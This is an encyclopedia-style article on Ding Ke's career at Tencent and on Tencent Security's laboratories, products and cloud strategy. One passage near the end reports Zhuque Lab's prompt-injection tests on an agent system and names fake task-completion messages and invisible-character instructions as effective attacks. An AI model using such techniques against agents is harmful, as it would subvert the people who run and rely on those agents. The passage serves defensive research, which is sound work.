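# Ding Ke: career at Tencent and leadership of Tencent Security

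## Posts and dates: from Tencent employee to head of Tencent Security

Ding Ke (丁珂) is a technology executive who was a vice president of the Chinese internet company Tencent by 2017. In 2019 and 2020 he spoke publicly for its security business, Tencent Security (腾讯安全), a brand for security products and services that dates to 2014, according to its own brochure. These appearances are the main evidence that he headed Tencent Security. His exact title is less certain, because press reports from those years give his corporate rank but no post.

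### Groups, ranks and posts

Tencent was founded in 1998 and has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Its page *About Us* lists communication and social services that connect more than a billion people, along with video games, cloud computing, marketing and financial technology. The company is divided into large business groups, whose heads usually have both a rank in the company and a post in the group. Tencent's *LU Shan*, for example, gives his rank as senior executive vice president and his post as president of the Technology and Engineering Group, which he has led since May 2012. One person can also head two groups, as the chief operating officer, Ren Yuxin, does with Interactive Entertainment and Platform & Content, according to Tencent's *REN Yuxin (Mark Ren)*.

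Vice president (副总裁) is a rank, and the earlier jobs in Lu's biography suggest roughly where it falls. They include general manager of a product division, vice president of one of the company's "systems" (an older kind of division) and senior vice president of another. If the titles can be taken at face value, a vice president is two steps below someone like Lu.

Tencent has many vice presidents at the same time, and their jobs have little in common. Jason Si is a vice president who runs Tencent's research institute, according to his biography in CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). Zhu Dianjun is a vice president and the company's editor-in-chief. The title alone therefore doesn't show what Ding ran. Tencent's individual businesses can also have vice presidents. HITB's *Yong Yang*, a conference biography, lists Yang as vice president of Tencent Cloud Computing, a title in the cloud business rather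 than the parent company. The reports on Ding all give his rank as vice president of Tencent itself.

Tencent Security belongs to the Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), which sells cloud and other services to companies and governments. Dowson Tong (汤道生) heads the group. He was its president in July 2019, according to *Tencent to open online security platform to companies* (Ouyang, 2019), a China Daily report on a Tencent security announcement. In January 2026, a press release from Tencent Cloud (2026) gave his titles as senior executive vice president of Tencent and CEO of CSIG. The change from "president" to "CEO" may only be a difference in translation, since the Chinese title, 总裁, can mean either.

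### The 2018 reorganisation

Before 2018, a different part of Tencent handled its security products. In January 2013 the company reorganized its Mobile Internet Group. According to The Next Web's *China's Tencent reorganizes yet again to tighten up mobile strategy* (2013), the group took responsibility for browsers, security, search and application platforms, while the mobile version of the QQ messenger moved to the social networking division and mobile games moved to interactive entertainment. The group's president, Liu Chengmin, retired, and Ren Yuxin took over while remaining chief operating officer.

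Huanqiu's *腾讯手机管家跃居行业第一 创新方法论首次披露* (2015), a long and rather admiring article published on a Chinese news site in December 2015, describes the level below through the team behind Tencent's security app for phones. The team worked in Guangzhou and had several hundred people, with special groups of about ten for research projects and important features. The only manager the article names is Shen Zixi, deputy general manager of the Wireless Security Products Department. It does not identify the department's business group, which after the 2013 changes was probably the Mobile Internet Group.

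Yong Yang, who had founded the Tencent Security Response Center, was general manager of a separate Security Platform Department. Tencent's undated *Data Security* page also describes a dedicated security team in the company's engineering group that protects Tencent's own products and services.

The restructuring of 30 September 2018, which people in China call "930" after the date, changed this arrangement. *腾讯智慧出行* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a Peking University teaching case about Tencent's car business, describes it as the company's third strategic upgrade, in which Tencent set up CSIG to pursue cloud computing and the "industrial internet" (Tencent's term for digital services that it sells to industries and government). The case does not deal with security. Tencent Security says in its brochure that the restructuring merged Tencent's security businesses and that business customers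 and consumers would get equal attention from then on. The brochure does not name CSIG or list the teams that moved and the groups they left.

Putting the two together gives the usual account, that Tencent gathered its security businesses into the new group. I̶t̶ 

fits the change in who spoke for security at the top of the company. Ren Yuxin addressed the China Internet Security Leaders Summit one August, as reported in Yicai Global's *China Internet Firms Need to Ramp Up Data Security, Tencent COO Says*. The report carries no year, but Ren warned of another attack like WannaCry, the ransomware outbreak of May 2017, so 2017 is the likely one. By July 2019 the senior Tencent speaker in Ouyang's report on the summit was Tong. Ren's current biography lists two business groups, and the Mobile Internet Group is not one of them.

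The merger probably did not include all of Tencent's security teams, since the engineering group had its own. Even with full charge of Tencent Security, Ding would therefore not have been in charge of all security at Tencent. The job would still have been broader than running a phone app or an antivirus program, because it covered both consumers and business customers.

### Ding's career in order

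None of the reports that give Ding's title between 2017 and 2020 includes the year he joined Tencent or any post he held before becoming vice president. The accounts of the security units in 2013 and 2015 name Liu, Ren and Shen, but not Ding. There is no evidence that he held one of the posts for which no one is named, such as the general manager's post implied by the mention of a deputy general manager.

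The earliest report to call Ding vice president is the South China Morning Post's *China's new cybersecurity law lacks detail, says Tencent VP*, which covers his remarks on the law at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing. The article is undated, but the law had come into effect on 1 June 2017 and was still new. The conference may well have been the August summit where Ren spoke, which would put Ding's remarks in the middle of that month, but nothing confirms this. Either way, Ding seems to have held the rank about a year before the 2018 reorganisation, so he didn't gain it from that change.

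It is less clear when he first took charge of security products. In 2017 he spoke about a data law at a security conference, which suggests he had some responsibility for the subject, but a company might also send a policy executive to give such a talk. The evidence is better for 30 July 2019, when he spoke at the fifth Cyber Security Summit (CSS), a yearly conference that Tencent co-hosts. Ouyang quotes Tong first and then Ding, who said "we" when discussing Tencent's security products for individuals and its plans for corporate customers.

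Ding's link to Tencent Security is plainer still in September 2020, when he spoke publicly about things one would expect the person in charge to discuss. At Tencent's digital ecosystem conference on 10 September, he set out what Tencent Security would do next, according to Huanqiu's *腾讯副总裁丁珂:云安全已成为安全主战场* (2020). The next day he appeared in a public conversation with Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to Huanqiu's *腾讯副总裁丁珂对话方滨兴院士* (2020), an article credited to the trade outlet 通信世界网, Ding drew on Tencent Security's work with its customers and explained how it trains new staff.

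Yet neither Huanqiu article nor Ouyang's calls Ding president or head of Tencent Security. The omission is a little odd, because Ouyang and the first Huanqiu article both give Tong's post at CSIG in full. Perhaps Ding had such a post and the journalists preferred his grander-sounding rank, which Huanqiu put in both headlines. Or perhaps he oversaw the business without a separate title.

| Title given to Ding | Date | Source | Tencent or independent |
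|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president | 2017, after 1 June | South China Morning Post | Independent |
| Vice president | 30 July 2019 | Ouyang, China Daily | Independent, reporting a Tencent announcement |
| Vice president | 10 September 2020 | Huanqiu | Independent, reporting a Tencent conference |
| Vice president | 11 September 2020 | Huanqiu, from 通信世界网 | Independent, reporting a Tencent conference |
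| President or head of Tencent Security | No date | None of these four | – |

The four reports are weaker as independent confirmations than they look in a table. Three of them come from events that Tencent hosted or co-hosted, and the reporters most likely took Ding's title from the programme. The Huanqiu article of 10 September also calls Tencent Security a leader in its field without attribution, which reads like company copy. This hardly matters for a job title, since Tencent is the authority on who its vice presidents are.

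Ding was probably the senior executive responsible for Tencent Security in 2019 and 2020. He spoke for it in both years, alongside the head of the group it belonged to, and no executive ranked between them appears in those reports. This is still an inference from speaking slots, which can mislead. In September 2026 Zhu Dianjun, the editor-in-chief, gave a talk in Jinan on how Tencent secures its AI models and agents. Zhao Guangli (2026), in *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, reports that Zhu went through the company's security products by name, including its access-control system and its firewall for AI models, but this alone doesn't show that he runs Tencent Security.

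### Present position

Ding's most recent dated title is vice president of Tencent, on 11 September 2020. It is unclear whether he still holds that title or still works at the company.

The business is active. On 4 December 2026, 每日经济新闻's *腾讯云Agentic SOC开放体验* (2026), a short item in a Chinese business newspaper, reported the launch of a tool in which AI agents check security alerts around the clock, citing Tencent Security. The item does not name any executive, and Zhao does not mention Ding or say who heads Tencent Security.

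Tong headed CSIG in January 2026, so whoever runs Tencent Security now probably reports to him. Ding probably did too, given the group's structure, but none of the reports on Ding identifies his superior. These sources contain no announcement of a successor and no report that Ding left.

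## The laboratories and products of Tencent Security

Tencent's security work began with its own messenger, QQ. According to techweb's history of the business, *腾讯安全20年“破茧”之路* (2020), people started paying for virtual outfits and other extras on QQ in 2003, when few of them knew how to protect an account. Accounts were presumably worth stealing by then. In techweb's view, Tencent had to learn security to protect QQ.

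### Consumer products

The first product, QQ Doctor (QQ医生), came out in 2006 and protected personal computers. Tencent later developed it into Tencent PC Manager (腾讯电脑管家). A phone app, QQ Security Assistant (QQ安全助手), followed in 2011 and became Tencent Mobile Manager (腾讯手机管家). Both dates come from Tencent Security's brochure.

PC Manager is mainly an antivirus program, which scans a computer for malicious files. Tencent wrote its own scanning engine for it, TAV. In June 2014 the program passed the VB100 test run by Virus Bulletin, a British testing organisation, both in its normal form and with only TAV switched on, according to Huanqiu's *电脑管家TAV满分通过VB100获国际认可*. To pass, a program has to detect every virus in a standard collection without any false alarms. Every program that passes has the same perfect score, so the test is more of a minimum standard than a ranking, although Huanqiu celebrates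 the result as a win for Chinese technology. The separate run with TAV alone suggests that the normal version still used a second engine.

Mobile Manager scans for viruses, and Tencent says it also blocks nuisance calls and messages, helps protect against theft, controls other apps and speeds up the phone. The speed boost was a large part of its appeal. Users could drag a small rocket on the home screen to free up memory, and the team told Huanqiu in 2015 that seven in ten users did so every day.

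In the third quarter of 2015, the research firm Analysys (易观智库) ranked Mobile Manager first among phone security apps, with active-user coverage of 42.0%. This probably means 42.0% of the people who used any such app used this one. The brochure describes the app's lead that year in terms of market share, but the figure isn't quite that, since one person can use several such apps. Tencent still says the app has the largest user base of its kind in China, but gives no number.

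### The seven laboratories

Tencent created the Joint Security Laboratory (腾讯安全联合实验室) in 2016 as an umbrella for its security researchers. Its seven member laboratories are Keen, Xuanwu, Zhanlu, Yunding, Anti-Fraud, Anti-Virus and Mobile Security. Together they cover connections, systems, applications, information, devices and the cloud, but the brochure doesn't assign these fields to individual laboratories or name any laboratory's leader. The laboratories' publications credit individual researchers, so they don't show who leads each laboratory either.

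Keen's best-documented result is a remote attack in September 2016, in which its researchers took control of some functions of a Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. According to *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017), they got in through the web browser on the car's central screen, over Wi-Fi or the mobile network, and from there reached the gateway. This small computer connects the screen to the CAN bus, the internal network on which the car's parts exchange commands. The gateway checked new software only against a checksum, which reveals accidental damage to a file but which anyone can recalculate after changing the file on purpose. The researchers could therefore install altered software, send their own commands (to open the boot, for example) and block some of the car's normal messages.

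Tesla released an over-the-air update 10 days after Keen submitted its research. It also introduced code signing, so its cars should accept only software with Tesla's cryptographic signature. An attacker can't recalculate a signature the way they can a checksum, so this fix addressed the underlying weakness.

This is one of the few results from the laboratories confirmed outside Tencent. A US government advisory, which appears in Vulners' *ICSA-16-341-01* (2016), describes both the flaw and Tesla's update. According to the advisory, the attack was complex and required the browser to be open already or the driver to open it, so an attacker could not take control of just any passing Tesla.

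Keen attacked a Tesla again the following year. *New Car Hacking Research* (2017), by Keen Security Lab of Tencent, reports that the team found new vulnerabilities in several parts of the car and took control of the CAN bus on the latest software, so code signing had evidently not blocked every attack.

Keen also has a platform, BinaryAI, that analyses the security of program files without their source code, which is usually unavailable for commercial software and malware. *KEENHash* (2025), a paper on comparing large numbers of such files, cites BinaryAI. Fudan University's *USENIX Security 2026 我实验室将有 8 篇论文在会上进行分享* (2026) lists Sen Nie, the first author of the Tesla paper, as a co-author of a 2026 paper on using AI agents for the same kind of analysis. The entry doesn't give the authors' employers, so it is only weak evidence that Keen is still active.

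Xuanwu is much better documented. Its older work consists largely of finding flaws in widely used software, including WinRAR, Adobe's PDF reader and Apple's operating systems. Its newer work is mostly about AI. One article covers "ghost dependencies", a risk that arises when AI coding agents choose software components for a programmer and bring in unsafe ones.

The laboratory has also built an AI system, Atuin, and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0%, according to Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*. It ran on GLM-5.1, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Xuanwu attributes the 15.3-point gap to the design of the system around the model. That is plausible, but different teams ran the two tests, and differences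 in their methods could explain some of the gap.

Xuanwu's researchers used to sign their articles "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab" and now sign them "Tencent Xuanwu Lab". The laboratory may only have shortened its name, but it may also have moved out of Tencent Security, and nothing on its site rules that out.

Less information is available about the other five laboratories. In a July 2019 report on phone fraud, Mobile Security said that a voice robot could call 800 to 1,000 people a day and that such calls had risen 14.8% in a year, according to Zhang (2019), in *Cold Callers, Phone Scammers Are Now Using AI Tech, Tencent Says*. *Jingyu Yang*, a Black Hat conference biography, describes a senior researcher at Anti-Virus who works on malware and connected devices and maintains a malware-analysis tool, HaboMalHunter. Yunding (云鼎) probably works on cloud security, since its name contains the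 Chinese character for "cloud". Anti-Fraud's subject is clear from its name, but the name Zhanlu doesn't indicate what that laboratory works on.

| Laboratory | Subject | Latest evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Keen (科恩) | Cars, program files | Tesla research in 2017; possibly the 2026 paper with Fudan |
| Xuanwu (玄武) | Software flaws, AI agents | AI research in 2026 |
| Zhanlu (湛泸) | Unclear | Brochure, 2019 or later |
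| Yunding (云鼎) | Probably cloud security | Brochure, 2019 or later |
| Anti-Fraud (反诈骗) | Fraud | Brochure, 2019 or later |
| Anti-Virus (反病毒) | Malware, connected devices | Brochure, 2019 or later |
| Mobile Security (移动安全) | Phones, nuisance calls | Phone-fraud report, July 2019 |

Tencent Cloud's sales page *Security Expert Service* still refers to "Tencent's seven security labs", but the page is undated and may be old. Only Xuanwu is clearly still active, although the other laboratories may be doing internal work that they don't publish.

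### What companies buy

The brochure lists just under 40 products for companies. An online shop shows how they fit together.

A visit to the shop first reaches its network, where security products examine incoming traffic and drop whatever looks like an attack, such as a flood of junk requests that would knock the site offline. At the application level, a web application firewall then checks individual requests and blocks attacks such as a database command hidden in the search box. For phone apps, Tencent Security sells tools that scan for weaknesses and scramble the code to make it harder to copy.

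Identity products establish who is logging in and what that person may open. This matters at least as much for the shop's staff as for its customers.

Tianyu (天御), the fraud-control line, is meant to detect visitors who log in correctly but intend to cheat. According to Tencent Cloud's *Anti-Fraud*, which appears to describe the same line under an English name, it estimates the risk from details of the device, the account's activity and the conditions of the connection. The shop can then refuse a voucher or ask for more proof of identity. The brochure's retail example is people who collect discounts on a large scale (羊毛党, roughly "wool-pullers"). Tianyu also has versions for financial fraud and harmful content.

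Data products protect the shop's records by encrypting them, masking private details and logging who has looked at what. Tencent Security claims a detection rate of up to 97% for hidden database commands, but doesn't describe the test behind the figure. Endpoint products run on the servers and on employees' computers and phones, where they look for viruses, known weaknesses and unsafe settings.

Threat intelligence lets the other products check files and internet addresses against records of earlier attacks. If a file or address has already been used in an attack elsewhere, a customer can block it at once. The data come from personal computers, phones, company email and the public cloud, so the consumer products probably supply some of the data used in the products sold to companies. Tencent Security says its database is the largest in the world, but outsiders have no obvious way to check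 this.

All of this produces many warnings. The security operations centre (SOC) collects them in one place so that a company's analysts can see what is happening and decide how to respond.

### AI products in 2026

By 2026 many customers had their own AI systems to protect. Tencent Security's products for them include a firewall for large-model applications, which checks both what users send to a model and what the model returns. It guards against prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), misuse of computing power and access beyond a user's permissions. Tencent also uses the firewall for its own models, as Zhu Dianjun explained in the Jinan talk that Zhao reports.

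AI agents are harder to protect than chatbots because they can use tools and act without asking. Zhu listed four products for protecting them: an AI Agent security centre, an AI Agent security gateway, the iOA access system and a product that watches network traffic for attacks. The aims are to identify a company's agents, limit what they can do, check their add-ons and record their actions. Zhao doesn't say which product serves which aim. Judging by the names, the centre probably keeps the list of agents and the gateway controls their connections to other systems.

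iOA is a "zero-trust" system, meaning that it checks every request for access, even one from inside the office. It may not be new, since the brochure already lists a zero-trust product without using that name.

On 4 September 2026 Tencent Cloud launched Wujing (无境), an AI system for penetration testing, in which a company has its own defences attacked to find weaknesses. Customers can use it before a new service goes live, as a regular check, ahead of an attack exercise, or to look for flaws in business logic, according to 证券时报's *腾讯云推出AI自主渗透测试产品“无境”* (2026). Flaws in business logic are mistakes in the rules of a service, such as letting a shop's customer use the same refund twice. Wujing runs online, so customers install nothing, and it keeps each customer's data separate on shared machines.

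Tencent Cloud also offers penetration tests carried out by people, and promotes them on its sales page by citing the experience of the seven laboratories. Wujing might take over some of that work, but the launch notice contains no comparison of the two.

Tencent Security made a similar addition to Tianyu on 29 June 2026, when it released three AI "experts" for protecting accounts and countering marketing abuse and financial fraud. Customers use them inside WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, according to 财经网's *腾讯风控专家上线WorkBuddy，覆盖账号保护、营销保护与金融反诈场景* (2026). 爱范儿's *第一批 Agent 员工上岗，腾讯云想帮企业把它们安顿好* (2026), published on 9 June, had already listed a Tianyu agent among Tencent's agent products, so the three experts may be a repackaging of it.

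### An alert in Agentic SOC

The newest product, Agentic SOC, opened for trial on 4 December 2026. Suppose one of the shop's servers contacts an unfamiliar address at three in the morning and the monitoring software raises an alert. In an ordinary SOC, an analyst looks up the address, finds out which program made the connection, checks who had logged in beforehand and decides whether the alert matters. The work is slow and rather dull because most alerts turn out to be harmless.

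In Agentic SOC, an AI agent investigates the alert and returns a verdict of compromised (失陷), suspicious (可疑) or normal (正常). It also writes a report that people can review, according to 每日经济新闻. For the server, "compromised" would mean that an attacker has probably got in, while "normal" might mean that the unfamiliar address belongs to a new backup service.

Tencent's announcement doesn't describe how the agent investigates. Alibaba Cloud had a product with the same name by March, and *Deep Dive* (2026) explains how that one works. A lead agent divides the work among specialised agents, each of which repeatedly reasons about what it knows, takes a step and looks at the result. Alibaba Cloud says this cuts an investigation from hours or days to minutes. Its agents also respond to attacks automatically. Tencent's announcement mentions only the verdict and the report, which would leave the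 response to people. That is closer to the research firm Gartner's description of such agents, in *Sangfor A3 SecOps*, as help for human operators with common tasks.

How useful this is depends on the agent's mistakes. The worst mistake is wrongly labeling an alert "normal", because analysts have little reason to open a report on an alert that seems harmless. An agent that labels nearly everything "suspicious" would be safer but would save hardly any work. The announcement has no figures on how often the agent wrongly labels alerts "normal" or how often it labels them "suspicious".

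Tencent Security announced both Agentic SOC and Wujing, but both carry Tencent Cloud's name. No report credits a particular laboratory or product to Ding.

### Zhuque Lab and the Security Platform Department

An agent that reads server logs may also read text that an attacker has planted there. Another Tencent team, Zhuque Lab (朱雀实验室), studies this kind of weakness. According to its *Vghost*, the lab tested an agent system, DeepSeek Harness, in 14,560 runs with various forms of prompt injection. False messages that a task was complete and instructions written in invisible characters were among the attacks that often worked.

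Tencent says that it founded Zhuque Lab in 2019 under the Security Platform Department, which is separate from Tencent Security. Zhuque is not one of the seven members of the Joint Security Laboratory. It studies the security of AI models and agents, publishes a free testing tool, A.I.G, and has a program for recognising AI-generated text and images. It also looks for flaws in ordinary software. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Security Advisories* lists 74 vulnerabilities in 23 products. One of the latest, dated 25 September 2026, is a flaw in the Linux operating system.

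The Security Platform Department is probably in the Technology and Engineering Group, though Tencent doesn't say so on Zhuque's site. The response center that Yong Yang founded watches for threats to Tencent itself, which matches the job of the engineering group's security team. Yang's other title is in the cloud business, which leaves some doubt. If the department belongs to the engineering group, Zhuque's work on AI was outside the business that Ding spoke for.

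## From protecting users to selling security: the direction under Ding

Tencent Security began by protecting Tencent's own users, and by 2020 it was selling protection to banks, shops and government offices. Ding publicly explained parts of this change between 2017 and September 2020, mostly at conferences that Tencent hosted or co-hosted. The decisions themselves appear under the company's name rather than Ding's.

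### The cybersecurity law of 2017

China's first cybersecurity law was still new when Ding discussed it at a conference in Beijing. According to the South China Morning Post, he called it progress overall and accepted that companies now had more responsibility for consumers' data, but he complained that the law left some of those responsibilities undefined. He wanted clearer guidelines written in advance because the industry moves so fast.

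These two wishes conflict slightly. Detailed rules written in advance are the most likely to miss later developments, while rules broad enough to last tend to be vague, which was what Ding disliked about the law. Still, a company would understandably rather learn the rules before it launches a service than be penalized for breaking them. Tencent had a direct interest, since its messaging app WeChat was one of several platforms under investigation on suspicion of breaking this law. The newspaper does not connect the investigation with Ding's remarks.

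Ding also wanted the law to protect the "soft assets" inside devices as well as the devices themselves, presumably meaning data above all. Replacing a stolen phone is easier than undoing the copying of the messages and payment details on it. Tencent's business consists largely of accounts, messages and payments, so data was most of what it had to protect.

### The "strategy officer"

On 21 May 2019 Tencent Security adopted its third description of itself, a "strategy officer" (安全战略官) for industries that were going digital. According to its brochure, it was a leading brand in personal security until 2015, when it began promoting a "new ecosystem" for internet security, which mostly meant working with other companies and security firms.

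The new name suggests an adviser whom a company's management consults before the IT department starts buying software. The brochure cites three changes in the market to justify the name. Industry had replaced individuals as the main party in need of security. Companies had previously bought protection to satisfy regulators, but now had to build it into their digital systems from the start. They also had to plan for attacks instead of waiting for them.

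Tencent Security offered threat intelligence, defence against attacks, day-to-day security management and long-term planning. For the planning service, which best fits the new name, consultants would draw up a security strategy to suit the customer's business and stage of growth. They could also design the customer's cloud systems or train its staff.

The brochure presents compliance as the old reason for buying security, yet it advertises plenty of compliance services, including advice on the European Union's data-protection law, the payment-card industry's security standard and China's graded protection scheme. Compliance was probably still a very good reason to buy, and the law that Ding discussed in 2017 must have strengthened it.

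The brochure doesn't credit Ding or anyone else with choosing the new description. If he was already in charge, he surely had a say in it, but that is a guess based on his position.

### The floor and the ceiling

Ten weeks later, on 30 July 2019, Tencent announced at the Cyber Security Summit (CSS) in Beijing that it would open its security platform to companies. Three government departments, including the Ministry of Public Security, support the summit, and its co-hosts include the Internet Society of China, a national standards institute and the body that certifies security products. Tencent could therefore present a sales plan there as part of a national discussion.

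The idea was that a company could buy a whole set of security services from Tencent instead of building its own. Tencent had sold to companies before. Ouyang reports that, according to Tencent, it had already built more than 20 security solutions with partners, and these made up 26% of its security product sales. Tencent gave no sales total, so the amount behind the 26% is unknown, and there is no earlier figure to show whether the share was growing.

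Ding argued at the summit that security is both a floor and a ceiling for a company's growth. For an online lender, the floor could be the protection it needs to keep its money and records safe. The ceiling could be set by how well it tells honest applicants from fraudsters. If it can't do this, it has to keep its loans small or check each applicant by hand, and it stops growing however many people want to borrow.

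The ceiling is the more useful half for a seller because it gives a company a reason to spend more than the minimum on security. But it is easy to overstate, since many companies stop growing because they lack customers or capital, which better security won't fix. Too many identity checks can also drive customers away. Ding allowed for this kind of trade-off, saying that Tencent wanted to help companies build up their security while balancing cost and efficiency.

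He went on to say that companies' best choice was "turning to mature platforms" and looking to industry experience. Even if weak security holds a company back, the company might do better with its own team or a specialist firm than with Tencent.

The best example of the ceiling came from Dowson Tong, the head of the Cloud and Smart Industries Group, rather than from Ding. Tencent had developed an online lending product with Huaxia Bank and built the system that assesses risk and handles the loans. According to Tencent, the system halved users' financing costs. Fraud affects the price of a loan, so a saving is plausible. But the system also relied on cloud computing and AI, which can make lending cheaper in ways that have little to do with security. Tencent didn't say what the loans had cost before or how much of the saving came from better risk control.

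### Why Ding wanted companies in the cloud

At Tencent's Digital Ecosystem Summit on 10 September 2020, Ding focused more on where companies should get security than on why they need it. He compared China's "new infrastructure" (investment in things like 5G networks and data centres) to a road, the industrial internet to a smart car, and security to the car's chassis. Huanqiu reported that he called cloud security the main battleground and moving to the cloud the "optimal solution" (最优解) to the security problems of the digital age.

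Ding explained the next day why companies should move to the cloud even though it was a battleground. Speaking at the sixth CSS, held online as part of the same event, he said that companies should solve the cloud's security problems with the cloud's own methods, according to Huanqiu's *CSS聚焦新基建 腾讯发布云原生安全体系 助力客户备战云上“主战场”* (2020).

In practice this means building protection into the platform. A company with its own servers typically buys security equipment for the traffic it expects, and if its traffic doubles in a week, the equipment may be overloaded. A cloud provider can add protection as it adds machines. Customers pay for what they use and don't have to install anything, so they save on staff and hardware.

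Huanqiu illustrates this with Tencent Meeting, the company's video-call service, but does not make clear whether Ding himself used the example. Use of the service rose sharply from February 2020, during the pandemic, and it passed ten million daily users within two months of its launch. Tencent added more than 100,000 cloud servers in eight days and released over 20 versions in 100 days. Security had to keep pace to protect the service, and Tencent Security says it did so by building on the cloud.

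During the pandemic, developers had to finish some mini programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat, in one to three days. Some of these were government apps that handled a lot of private information. Tencent Security offered developers a package they could switch on from the cloud, with extra data checks for government offices and fraud control for shops.

At the same conference, Tencent Security launched a "cloud-native" protection system meant to give customers the kind of security Tencent used itself. Ding said the aim was to make security affordable, simple to use and good enough to trust.

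### Weighing the cloud argument

Tencent Meeting shows that protection in the cloud can grow very fast, but it is much weaker evidence that other companies should move to the cloud. The service belongs to Tencent, runs on Tencent's cloud and could call on a security staff of more than 3,500, by the company's own count. Huanqiu's article has no figures on the attacks that Tencent Security stopped or missed, and it doesn't compare Tencent Meeting with a similar service on private servers. Tencent also sells cloud services, so it earns money when companies take Ding's advice.

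The advice is still sensible for a small company with no security staff. Few small firms could hire specialists, but a large provider can spread their cost over many customers.

Moving to the cloud is less obviously right for a large company that already has its own data centre. Such a company often moves only some of its systems and then has two kinds to protect. In Deloitte's *2021网络安全前瞻调研报告* (2021), a survey of nearly 600 executives at companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, 41% of the heads of information technology and information security named transformation and increasingly complex hybrid systems as their biggest challenge. This suggests that moving takes a lot of management, which Ding's "optimal solution" leaves out, but the survey doesn't show that these companies became less safe.

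Relying on one provider also has risks. If a company runs its services and security tools on the same platform, one failure can take down both. A flaw in the platform can expose many customers at once. Leaving also gets harder over time, as staff learn the provider's tools and build their procedures around them.

A company can limit these risks by keeping backups elsewhere or buying its security from someone else. It has many sellers to choose from. *竞合相济,相向而行* (2023), an announcement by the market-research firm IDC, describes cloud security as a market in which security companies, cloud providers and telecoms operators both compete and cooperate. Tencent Security worked with three security companies, Topsec, NSFOCUS and Sangfor, on a white paper about cloud-native security released at the 2020 summit. So a company can accept Ding's advice to move to the cloud without buying Tencent's security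 products, but it would lose some of the convenience of built-in protection, a convenience that is a large part of his case.

### The exchange with Fang Binxing

Fang Binxing, the engineering academician who shared the stage with Ding on 11 September, began with five technologies: mobile internet, the internet of things, cloud computing, big data and artificial intelligence. In his view, security problems are attached to a "host" technology, and no general defence works for all of them. Anyone who wants to defend a technology, or make it immune, must first find its natural weaknesses.

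One product could probably not deal with all three of the risks Fang described at the summit. Connecting factories by 5G may expose production lines that used to be closed to the outside. Combining data in the cloud may put privacy at risk, and a fault in a self-driving car may kill its passengers.

Fang also wanted laws, institutions with trained staff, working procedures and an emergency plan, because he thought technology was not enough. People need to know beforehand who reports an incident, who gives the orders and which departments must help.

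According to Huanqiu's report of the conversation, Ding described two changes that puzzled his customers. Company systems no longer had a clear boundary, and security products could no longer follow a fixed upgrade schedule. Research, supply chains and production all generated new data that needed protection.

Ding argued that security is never absolute, and that a company has to decide how much it wants at a reasonable cost and then build it in along with its code and production systems. He called the result a "security immune system" and said managers should plan it as part of their business strategy and introduce it early in development. He also talked about training people through university partnerships and hacking contests, and mentioned that Tencent's Keen laboratory had just won the contest at DEF CON, a well-known security conference.

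Fang and Ding clearly agreed on planning and staff, but the report, which stresses their agreement, understates how much they differed on the cloud. Fang listed it as one of five technologies with their own weaknesses, while Ding recommended it as the best answer for companies that were going digital. Both can be right if the cloud is simply where a company runs its defences. But moving a factory's records to the cloud does not fix a badly designed controller on the production line, which Fang's approach would catch and Ding's might miss.

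Fang's advice is harder to follow, however, because a small company can't study the weaknesses of every technology it uses. It will have to pay someone who can, and may end up relying on a platform like Tencent's after all.

Fang has since done similar work on large language models. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, separates the risks inside a model from those that arise in its use.

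### Who decided what

In the public case, the floor and ceiling, the chassis, and the argument for the cloud came from Ding, and the Huaxia Bank example came from Tong. Tong also said in September 2020 that every organisation needed a security system built around protecting data at every step, which is close to what Ding had asked of the law three years earlier. Huanqiu's articles of 10 and 11 September give Tong's remark in identical words, so both probably draw on the same press release and count as one source.

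Reports describe the repositioning, the opening of the platform and the cloud-native system as decisions of Tencent or Tencent Security. None says that Ding proposed or approved them.

The speaker list for the 2020 summit gives a better indication of Ding's position. He comes first among the Tencent executives who attended, followed by two vice presidents of Tencent Security, Fang Bin and Li Wei, and then by Dong Zhiqiang, the general manager of Tencent Cloud's security business. The order doesn't establish who reported to whom, but it is what one would expect if Ding ran Tencent Security and Fang and Li worked under him.

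### After September 2020

In June 2023, Ding presented "digital security immunity" (数字安全免疫力), a Tencent Security framework. Its name recalls the "immune system" he had mentioned to Fang Binxing in 2020, but that remark was too brief and general to show whether the framework developed from it.

Tencent had meanwhile kept to its 2020 course. *可持续社会价值报告（2021）*, its report on its social role, presents security as one of four "engines" with which Tencent helps other industries, with cloud-native protection and zero trust at its core. The report also lists more than 1,500 patent applications in cloud security. Huanqiu had given the same number in 2020 for patents Tencent had already obtained, so it may have mistaken applications for patents.

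By 2026 the subject was AI. According to Tencent Cloud, Tong argued at Davos in January that customers want a choice of AI models. The argument was more about usefulness than security. Zhu Dianjun spoke on AI security in Jinan on 15 September, at a forum on AI security governance during China's national cybersecurity week.

Zhu's theme was that the stronger a model is, the greater the responsibility for its safety. Zhao reports that Zhu began with how Tencent protects its own models. It isolates the computers used for training so that data and model files don't leak, and runs finished models on hardware that shields users' information. Its AI agents need separate permission for each tool they use. Zhu then turned to the tools Tencent offers to companies and individuals.

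Ding's side had made its case in much the same order in 2020, presenting Tencent Meeting first and the products afterwards. Tencent was then mainly offering to protect other companies' systems, but in 2026 Zhu also had to persuade people that Tencent's own models and agents were safe.

Customers still reach Tencent's security products through its cloud. Those who want to try Agentic SOC, for example, find it in Tencent Cloud's security centre, according to 每日经济新闻.
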